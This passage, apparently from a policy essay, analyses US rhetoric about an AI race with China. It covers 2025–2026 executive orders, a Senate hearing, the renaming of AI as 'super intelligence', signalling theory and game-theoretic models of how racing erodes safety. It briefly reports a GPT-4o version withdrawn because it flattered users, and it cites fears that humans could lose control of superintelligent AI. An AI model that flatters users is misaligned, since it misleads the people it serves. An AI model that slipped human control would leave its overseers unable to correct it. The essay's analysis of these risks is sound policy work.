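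The Action Plan is a list of recommendations, so these passages are better evidence of what the administration was willing to endorse than of what agencies did. They count against the simplest version of the pessimistic hypothesis, that officials who believe in a race stop thinking about safety. They are consistent with a weaker version, that these officials keep only the safety measures that cause no delay.

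### First to AGI, or first in the market

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI. In July 2025 the White House published a plan for winning the AI race that did not set AGI as a goal. Most of the plan's proposals would make sense even if AI models improved only slowly, because they concern power plants, exports, worker training and the use of existing tools.

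On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose was to speed up scientific discovery by combining the Energy Department's supercomputers and data with AI. The commission had used the same comparison to call for a crash programme to build a new kind of AI. The National Security Strategy that the White House released soon afterwards was also closer to the market view. It expressed the hope that American technology and standards, including in AI, would drive the world forward.

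The two aims can support each other. Foreign sales fund research, and a better model is easier to sell. They conflict when a sale helps a rival catch up, and the Action Plan's policy on open-weight models is the plainest case. The plan calls for leading American open models because they could become global standards in business and research and so have "geostrategic value". Its third part also calls for preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". But a company in Shenzhen can download an American open-weight model as easily as one in Nairobi can, so a more useful model attracts more users abroad but also helps rivals more.

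Chip exports raise a milder version of the problem. Chips are physical objects that the United States can license, track and sometimes refuse to sell, so the White House could propose both wide exports and strict denial without contradicting itself, provided that the tracking worked. Its description of an alliance that countries would join willingly is harder to reconcile with its threat of tariffs against members that did not copy American controls. A government deciding whether to build on American technology would have to consider that Washington might later use that dependence against it.

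US documents also contradict each other on AI safety in the armed forces. The Action Plan argued that unpredictable behaviour made advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, and that research on how models work would let the military use them more fully. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the forces to become "AI-first" and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its operators intend. He would therefore accept some of the unreliability that the Action Plan treated as an obstacle to adoption. His argument is much closer to what critics of race framing fear.

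### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump signed the order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with cyber security and gives agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects classified systems, leads the part on testing. Its director uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to pick partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

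Trump wrote in his order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also relied on voluntary access to test commercial models, so the two presidents differed less on this point than their language suggests. Biden's tests covered more dangers than Trump's order, which covered only cyber capabilities, though the Action Plan had recommended tests for weapons risks as well.

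The period of access shrank during drafting from the 90 days set in earlier versions, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A developer that held back a model for 90 days could have lost its entire lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, as measured in late 2026, while 30 days would use up a third to a half of that lead. But those measurements came after the order, and lobbying or impatience could equally explain the change. Access also need not delay a release, since officials can test a model while its developer prepares to sell it.

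Trump's order refers to "exploitation and theft by adversaries" but does not name China, and neither did his January 2025 order. Presidential orders instruct American officials, who do not need to be told which adversary the president means, and leaving out the name avoids an insult that Chinese diplomats would have to answer.

### Congress names China

Senators were more open about competition with China. On 11 June 2026, nine days after Trump signed the order, the Senate banking committee, which oversees export controls, held a hearing called *AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance*. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the United States could not afford to let "China or any other adversary" gain a technological edge in AI. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that competition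 with China was central to the hearing and that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead.

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, made the strongest claim, saying that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI. He said whichever country led would dictate how the world economy works and hold the military "high ground". The White House's Action Plan describes similar benefits of leading, but most of it covers what Americans should build, sell and use, whereas Banks focused mainly on preventing China from winning.

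Hearings don't commit anyone to a policy, and senators speak at them partly to be quoted at home. The bipartisan agreement was also narrower than it may seem. One senator can want America to stay ahead because a lead gives it room to be cautious, while another thinks caution would lose the lead, and both would agree with the chairman that China must not gain an edge. The hearing does show that the term "dominance" had spread beyond the White House, at least among the Republicans who chose the hearing's title.

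### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

President Trump's language became simpler and more sweeping in September 2026. He said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America was leading "China, and all others". Rendall and colleagues treat the remarks as part of an American narrative that a race is already under way. They cite a New York Times article of 14 September, whose headline was about Trump's view that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI.

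Unlike the Action Plan's version of the race, the slogan does not mention allies, standards or market share, or explain what a country would win. Taken literally, it means that every other contest depends on AI. An official who believed that would find it very hard to justify a delay for testing, because no ordinary benefit could be worth the risk of losing. But a slogan written in capitals is weak evidence of what a president believes, and even weaker evidence of what his officials will do.

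Eight days later, at the United Nations, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and declared that the United States would continue racing to become the undisputed world leader in the technology (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Within the same week, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) contrasts that agreement with Trump's earlier statements that beating China was the main thing that mattered in AI. Trump evidently saw no difficulty in pursuing both the race and the dialogue. Refusing international control leaves him free to race, and a channel to Beijing limits the damage if something goes wrong.

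### From artificial to super intelligence

Trump also proposed a new name for the technology in the United Nations speech, saying that "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Trump signed the resulting order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September (The White House, 2026). According to Stanciuc, it cites no consultation other than the poll.

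The order changed almost nothing in law. It defines super intelligence, or SI, as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Trump's January 2025 order used the same statutory definition, which is broad enough that it could cover a spam filter. The new order exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and it told Kratsios to advise on whether Congress should also replace "artificial intelligence" in the statute.

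The White House presented the change as praise for American inventors, arguing that the old name undersold today's frontier systems, which do much more than imitate human intelligence. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing fits Politico's explanation, since the White House also announced a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on the day of the signing.

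If Trump meant the new name to reassure people, it was an odd choice, because superintelligence in the researchers' sense is what many critics of the industry most fear. Jason Blazakis made this point in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He wrote that technology optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to bring extraordinary progress and prosperity, but that the word "superintelligence" suggests doomsday to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building it before anyone knows how to control it could end in human extinction. Trump seemed to notice the problem on 4 December, when he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

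There is little sign so far that anyone abroad has taken the name literally. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House announcement that China had agreed to use the new term in their talks. A government that read the name as a threat would have had reason to refuse. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao was dismissive of the term. He argues, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), that a new administrative label does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity much outside the technology sector, especially in America. He is one academic writing about economics, so his essay does not establish how Chinese military planners read the term.

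In the US, the new name has so far changed paperwork more than policy. Giella found that most officials had complied, but inconsistently. The State Department called one programme its flagship effort on super intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects had "AI" in their titles. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Trump called people who kept using it "the enemy", which made the choice of term a test of political loyalty and gave foreign readers another reason not to treat "super intelligence" as a statement of technical ambition.

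The most practical problem may be confusion in lawmaking. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, using the word as researchers do. Under the definition in Trump's order, the same ban would cover every AI system in the country, including email filters. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that same week that Congress would refuse to adopt the president's usage and would keep "super intelligence" for a frontier model at or near that level.

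## Signalling theory: what words and costly actions tell a rival

Chinese officials who read American promises to lead, dominate or win in AI have to work out whether Washington wants to dominate China or is only afraid of falling behind. Signalling theory, the part of international relations that studies how states learn about each other's intentions, starts from the idea that words and actions are informative only to the extent that governments with different intentions would say or do different things.

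### Why rivals discount words

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it proves false. Rivals discount it because a government with something to hide would say the same thing. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that what a government would hide depends on the situation. A state bargaining over a disputed island wants to seem readier to fight than it is, so its rival should be suspicious of tough talk. Rivals should instead be suspicious of friendly talk from a state that is gaining power and wants to be left alone, because it has reason to seem friendlier than it is.

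Words are more credible when the speaker gains nothing by deceiving the listener. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted an accidental nuclear war, so both could use the hotline they set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Yoder argues that bargaining states also have reason to be honest about which issues matter most to them, because honesty gets them the concessions they most want.

Repeating a message consistently over a long period also makes it slightly more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It calls private diplomatic assurances a textbook case of cheap talk, but argues that officials who keep stressing the same goals give a rival some evidence, even if it is noisy. A president who told a hawkish Congress that China's AI programme looked defensive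 would be more believable than one who said so at a summit banquet, but saying it to Congress would hurt him politically, so it would no longer be cheap talk.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Chinese officials think Washington is equally likely to be seeking domination or defence. They believe that 90 per cent of domination-seeking governments would give a speech about American "dominance" in AI, but that 70 per cent of defensive governments would too, because the word is popular at home. They also believe that 10 per cent of domination-seeking governments and 60 per cent of defensive ones would make a concession such as letting foreign inspectors check how much compute American developers are using.

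Suppose there are 200 possible American governments, of which 100 seek domination and 100 are defensive. If 90 of the domination-seekers and 70 of the defensive governments would give the speech, then 90 of the 160 giving it, or 56 per cent, would be seeking domination. Only 70 governments would make the concession, and 10 of those, or 14 per cent, would be seeking domination. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence.

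| What Beijing sees | Domination-seekers, out of 100 | Defensive governments, out of 100 | Belief that Washington seeks domination, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance speech | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| No dominance speech | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Concession | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| No concession | 90 | 40 | 69% |

The speech does little to change Chinese officials' beliefs because both kinds of government would probably give it. Dropping the speech or refusing the concession would each give Beijing more information than giving the speech. Five dominance speeches would raise officials' belief that Washington seeks domination to 78 per cent if they treated each speech as independent evidence. Repetition should count for less than that, because a government that has given the speech once is likely to give it again whatever its aims. Officials' starting beliefs also matter a great deal. Those who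 began 90 per cent sure that Washington sought domination would still put the probability at 60 per cent after the concession.

Nobody knows how likely each kind of American government is to promise to keep America ahead. But the Biden and Trump administrations both made that promise despite their different policies, so a rival probably can't learn much from the promise alone about which kind it faces.

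### Four ways to make a signal costly

A costly signal is an action that is believable because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to bear its cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to create this cost. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them later if they don't follow through, typically by making a promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment audience costs. Leaders sink costs when they spend money upfront that they cannot recover, as when they mobilise troops.

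Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later behaviour. Combining those two properties gives four kinds of signal, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs. A state incurs instalment costs in the future whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs at the start, but can recover some of them by keeping its word. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied all four kinds to AI.

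| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Effect of its later behaviour | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing checks on AI systems, and accounting for the chips in data centres |
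| Reducible costs | At the start | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Real signals usually mix these kinds. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is an instalment cost, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base. Instalments convince a rival only if it expects the state to keep paying. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI was weak in this respect because it left the model tests to his successor.

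Building data centres resembles mobilising troops. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation sinks costs and also ties a state's hands, because it improves the state's chances if war comes. In his model, states can bluff with such actions, which models of pure sunk costs or pure hand-tying had ruled out. Paying for a huge computing cluster would likewise sink costs and improve a government's position in a race, so it would not prove how far the government meant to go. Private data centres are even weaker evidence of the government's intentions, because companies have commercial reasons to build them.

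In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when the costs were high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. A token gesture on AI safety may therefore not make Washington more credible to Beijing, while chip controls, which cost American companies sales, are expensive enough to be taken seriously.

### When firmness works and when it backfires

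Beijing might believe an American signal of resolve and still respond in a way Washington does not want. Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* gives two accounts of how this happens. In the deterrence model, firmness prevents challenges. If a government makes concessions in the hope of goodwill, its rival concludes that threats work, asks for more, and ignores later warnings. In the spiral model, firmness frightens a defensive rival into arming. The first government takes the new weapons as proof of hostility and becomes firmer still.

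Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) illustrates the deterrence model with Britain's concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Its example of the spiral model is Germany's naval build-up before the First World War, which prompted Britain to build more ships and move closer to France.

The deterrence model requires a rival that wants more than it admits but will back down if the risk looks high enough, while the spiral model requires one that mainly wants to protect what it has and can't tell that the other side's firmness is defensive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, adds that a state that sincerely thinks its unreasonable demands are fair will treat firmness as an attack, so concessions may be safer.

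The handout also warns against conceding resources that make a rival stronger, because a stronger rival may enlarge its aims. This is a serious point in favour of American hawks, since compute is such a resource. The warning applies less to concessions such as letting inspectors count chips in an American data centre, which would give China information but no additional processing power.

The optimistic hypothesis about race framing assumes that China fits the deterrence model, while the pessimistic one assumes that it fits the spiral model. China's behaviour does not easily show which is right. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) says that the same hostile action can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that scholars needed the archives to find out which had driven the superpowers. A Chinese government that wanted to dominate AI would subsidise its own chip industry,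 but so would one that feared losing access to foreign chips.

A worse possibility is what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, in which two states are both willing to give up expansion in return for safety but cannot both be safe at the same time. If each feels secure only with a larger army than the other, mutual understanding will not satisfy both. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead creates this problem if Beijing adopts it too. The race could then continue even if Washington convinced Chinese leaders that it had no wish to attack them.

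The more a state would lose by being exploited, the more it fears exploitation. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The United States and China can therefore both wait if a lead in AI is temporary, but not if it is permanent. A Chinese official who took Trump's slogan "Whoever wins AI, wins" literally would have good reason to hurry, even if he thought American intentions were peaceful.

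Jervis also reprinted part of a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson worked out what would happen if Britain alone built a railway, if Russia alone did, and if both did. He favoured building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia had a railway. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Similarly, none of the main US strategy papers and orders on AI offers a mutual slowdown.

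### Building trust in small steps

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states can escape this kind of trap through reassurance, which means signalling that they will not exploit a rival's restraint. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played a game for money. Each player was either benign or hostile, and knew only the odds that their partner was benign. Benign players earned $1 if both sides cooperated and 67 cents if they exploited a cooperative partner. For hostile players, these payments were reversed. Both types earned 33 cents if neither side cooperated, and nothing if they cooperated but their partner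 did not.

Each pair played two rounds, and the researchers varied how much the first was worth compared with the second. If the first round is worth very little, a hostile player can lose little by cooperating and then cheat when more is at stake, but if it is worth a great deal, a benign player may be too afraid to cooperate. Given the payments and a one-in-three chance that each player is benign, rational benign players should cooperate in the first round and rational hostile players should refuse when that round is worth between two-thirds and two times the value of the second.

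The players behaved roughly as Kydd's model predicts, but much less reliably. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. First-round cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when cooperating was riskier. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth double. When players started with a one-in-three chance that the other was benign, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd, by contrast, had argued that benign states could always reassure each other, however little they trusted each other at first, if they began with small enough stakes.

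Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, but their task was easier because they had clear payoffs and known odds, which Washington and Beijing lack. If the model applies to AI at all, a joint declaration about safety probably involves too little risk to build much trust, and a one-sided halt to frontier development is too risky for even a defensive government to try. The useful concessions fall between these two in risk.

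### Why reassurance about AI is especially hard

In the experiment, both players stayed equally powerful, whereas a breakthrough in AI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. Yoder argues that such shifts make friendly signals less believable, because a state that expects to become stronger has reason to cooperate while it is still vulnerable, whatever it plans to do later. The same shift makes its threats more believable, because it will be even better able to fight later.

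Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to an extreme case, in which AI gives the United States an advantage so large that it can impose its will indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but rivals might fear it anyway. In that case, sunk costs and instalment costs would not reassure them, because an aggressive America would gain even more than a restrained one by avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be willing to bear the same costs and wait.

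Tying hands has a different weakness. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yoder cites studies in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, while Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, Washington could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But the assets might be worth less than the gains from cheating.

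The conclusion is less bleak for realistic cases. Chinese leaders may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it against them. Washington would then only need to make them less worried. But promises of "dominance" add to their worry, to whatever small extent Beijing takes them seriously.

Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it easier to turn civilian AI to military use, so a rival has trouble telling what a state is developing them for. This also makes restraint hard to demonstrate. A country can show that it has scrapped its bombers, but a rival can't tell from outside whether a model that helps chemists design medicines also helps the armed forces.

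### Several audiences at once

American officials rarely speak only to Beijing. A president may use the word "dominance" to please voters, and a senator may use it to win support for a bill, but Chinese officials read both. In the worked example, the speech's popularity at home is why 70 per cent of defensive governments would give it. A reader who understands American politics would therefore treat the speech as weak evidence. If Chinese officials wrongly thought only 30 per cent of defensive governments would give it, the same speech would raise their belief from 50 to 75 per cent.

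Leaders tend to overlook this risk. Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that they generally think their own intentions are clear, especially when they are not planning to expand, so they seldom try to see their actions as an adversary would. Even friendly governments can draw the wrong conclusion. In 1907 and 1908, Theodore Roosevelt described America's dispute with Japan as tense, hoping Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials instead decided that Washington needed a warning, and became less willing to help.

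CSET warns that when Washington promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, it may alienate partners that do not share those principles and be accused of hypocrisy. An American chief executive who talks about beating China to impress investors may also influence what Beijing believes about the US government. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

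Speaking privately to Beijing solves only part of this problem. An official can explain that a speech was meant for voters, but a government that really wanted domination would offer the same explanation.

### Can rhetoric become costly?

Race rhetoric may become harder to abandon if officials repeat it for years. A president who has told voters that America must beat China could lose political support by accepting limits on American AI, and his opponents could quote his speeches against him. Yoder notes that voters are more likely to punish leaders for making concessions than for showing strength. The speeches would then tie the president's hands in Fearon's sense, but they would commit him to competing. A defensive president could trap himself this way as easily as an ambitious one, so Beijing would learn that Washington was likely to keep racing, but not whether its motives were defensive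 or ambitious.

So far, public promises to win the AI race seem to constrain US leaders only weakly. Trump's promise at the United Nations to keep racing did not stop him from agreeing to a dialogue with Xi Jinping that week. A promise to "win" is also hard to break, because nobody has defined winning and a president can sign an agreement and call it a victory. According to Yoder, Fearon doubted that leaders could tie their hands for long, because leaders and circumstances change. A law or a long-term contract would probably bind a future president more tightly than an old speech.

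If the rhetoric did become costly, concessions would be rarer but more convincing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the share of defensive governments willing to make the concession in the worked example fell from 60 to 30 per cent, and the share of domination-seekers fell from 10 to 2 per cent. A concession would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington sought domination from 50 per cent to 6 per cent, rather than to 14 per cent.

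## Does a race make AI development faster or safer? Models and arguments

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between developing AI cautiously and racing, without knowing what the other will do. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both take more risks and neither gets far ahead. A country that is cautious while its rival races gets 0. Whether racing makes sense depends on what a country gets if it races and its rival does not.

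### When caution pays

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Race for a prize of 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race for a prize of 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the prize is 4, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a country certain that its rival would be cautious would do better by racing.

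If the prize is 2, each country prefers to be cautious if the other is cautious and to race if the other races. In this trust dilemma, the best choice depends on what each expects the other to do. A country that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be cautious expects 1.8 from caution (60 per cent of 3) and 1.6 from racing (60 per cent of 2 plus 40 per cent of 1). At 40 per cent, it expects 1.2 from caution and 1.4 from racing. At 50 per cent, the two choices have the same expected payoff.

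Race framing can change how large the prize seems. An official who comes to believe that whoever wins AI wins everything may value the prize at 4 instead of 2, and then no assurance from Beijing will make caution the better choice. If the prize rises only to 2.5, a country needs to be 67 per cent confident of its rival's caution before caution is the better choice, and at 2.9 it needs to be 91 per cent confident. Fear of losing also raises the confidence needed. If the prize stays at 2 but officials value being left behind at −2 instead of 0, they need 75 per cent confidence.

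Framing can also change what each government believes about the other without changing any payoff. If American speeches lead Chinese officials to put the chance of American caution at 40 per cent instead of 60, China should race, and the United States should then race in response, though both would have preferred not to. Warnings about shared dangers can instead encourage caution by making mutual racing less attractive. If both governments come to value it at 0.5 instead of 1, each needs only 33 per cent confidence in the other's caution to choose caution itself.

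Much of the public argument is about which of these games the two countries are in. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common claim that "if we don't build it, then they will", which treats racing as the best choice whatever others do. Nobody can measure the payoffs, so nobody can settle the question by calculation. The game also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but competing companies build American frontier AI. A cautious president would have to restrain them before Beijing had reason to trust American restraint.

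### How much safety a racer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in a journal in 2016), models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

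A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When considering a slight cut to its safety level, each team therefore weighs a higher chance of winning, which matters more if enmity is high, against a higher chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. For two teams with a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 1, that gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity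 raises the safety level to 1, which makes both teams completely safe.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the danger in every case, as does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually increases the danger, so the researchers thought encouraging teams to merge would help. More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

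When all capabilities are known in the model, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a limit of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, as American hawks say, but a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the safety level unchanged.

The runner-up's enmity, rather than the leader's own, limits how many precautions the leader can take. The leader has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer thinks it worth gambling on even fewer. Applied to the United States and China, this means that the more Chinese leaders dread an American victory, the fewer precautions an American front-runner can take. Promises of "dominance" that increase this dread would then make American AI development less safe, even if they had no effect on American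 opinion.

In this model, a team can gain on its rivals only by skimping on safety. Real developers can also buy more chips or hire more researchers without necessarily making their systems more dangerous. The model shows why competition can make AI less safe, but it does not estimate how much a race would speed up AI development.

There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, presented it in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection whose contributors disagree with one another. Companies' safety documents typically described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepted that better procedures explained part of the change.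 But he argued that if they explained all of it, companies would also have been fixing more known faults before release, and he cited a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users. He also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

These companies were mainly worried about each other, so the evidence supports the claim that competition reduces caution, but it doesn't show that competition with China, or talk about it, made them less cautious.

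### RAND's model and its ways out

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) tried to identify what puts two countries in a prisoner's dilemma and what would get them out. In their model, the United States and China each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, its chance is higher. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, which represents dangers such as a loss of control, new weapons or war.

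Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, leaving its rival with 30 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points, multiplied by the difference of 60 between first and second place, are worth 12. If the shared loss from accelerating is 8, a country gains by accelerating alone, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 20, accelerating alone leaves the country worse off, and mutual caution becomes stable.

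In general, Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and c is the shared cost. When c is greater, they call the result a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma above. Mutual acceleration is still stable in that game, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the cost whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of coming first. With the numbers above and a cost of 20, a country does better by being cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to be cautious (12 divided by 20).

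The inequality suggests several ways to avoid a race. Governments could narrow the gap between first and second place by sharing the benefits of AGI. They could choose safety measures that add little delay, so that a careful country is almost as likely to come first. The 30 days of voluntary government access in Trump's June 2026 order fit that approach better than the 90 days in earlier drafts. Governments could also agree that the dangers are larger than they had assumed. The researchers emphasize verification most, meaning ways for each country to check what the other is doing, because even a government that prefers caution will race if it cannot tell whether its rival is racing.

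Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. The outcome depends heavily on how soon they expect AGI. In the case with a shared cost of 8, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and each country keeps to one strategy, mutual caution holds as long as it earns about 0.4 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, mutual caution has to earn 4 more. Countries can also threaten to retaliate against a rival that breaks an agreement, but the threat is weaker if the contest may end before they can carry it out. Officials who say that AGI is close therefore make restraint harder, whether or not they are right.

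The model makes important simplifications, many of which the researchers list. It assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, and that they direct their companies. If Washington put the shared cost at 8 and Beijing put it at 20, Washington would race and Beijing would have to follow, even though it would prefer mutual caution. And if companies are already going as fast as their money and chips allow, a government that adopts race framing may change the safety rules more than the speed of development. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also works through a series of games and adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Root concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

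Because people put very different numbers into the inequality, two officials can accept the same model and disagree completely about racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in "dominance" expect the first country with superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, to gain overwhelming power, so they see a huge difference between first and second place. Believers in "extinction" expect equally fast progress but think humans will lose control, so they see a huge shared harm. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power, so they see both the difference and the harm as smaller.

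### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and, if necessary, "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would repeatedly improve themselves. He expected this to be the most dangerous period.

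If the shorter estimates of the American lead are right, American laboratories could slow down for safety only briefly before China caught up. A company that paused would also give its American competitors time to gain on it. A national lead helps safety only if the government, or an agreement between companies, makes all the American laboratories near the frontier slow down together.

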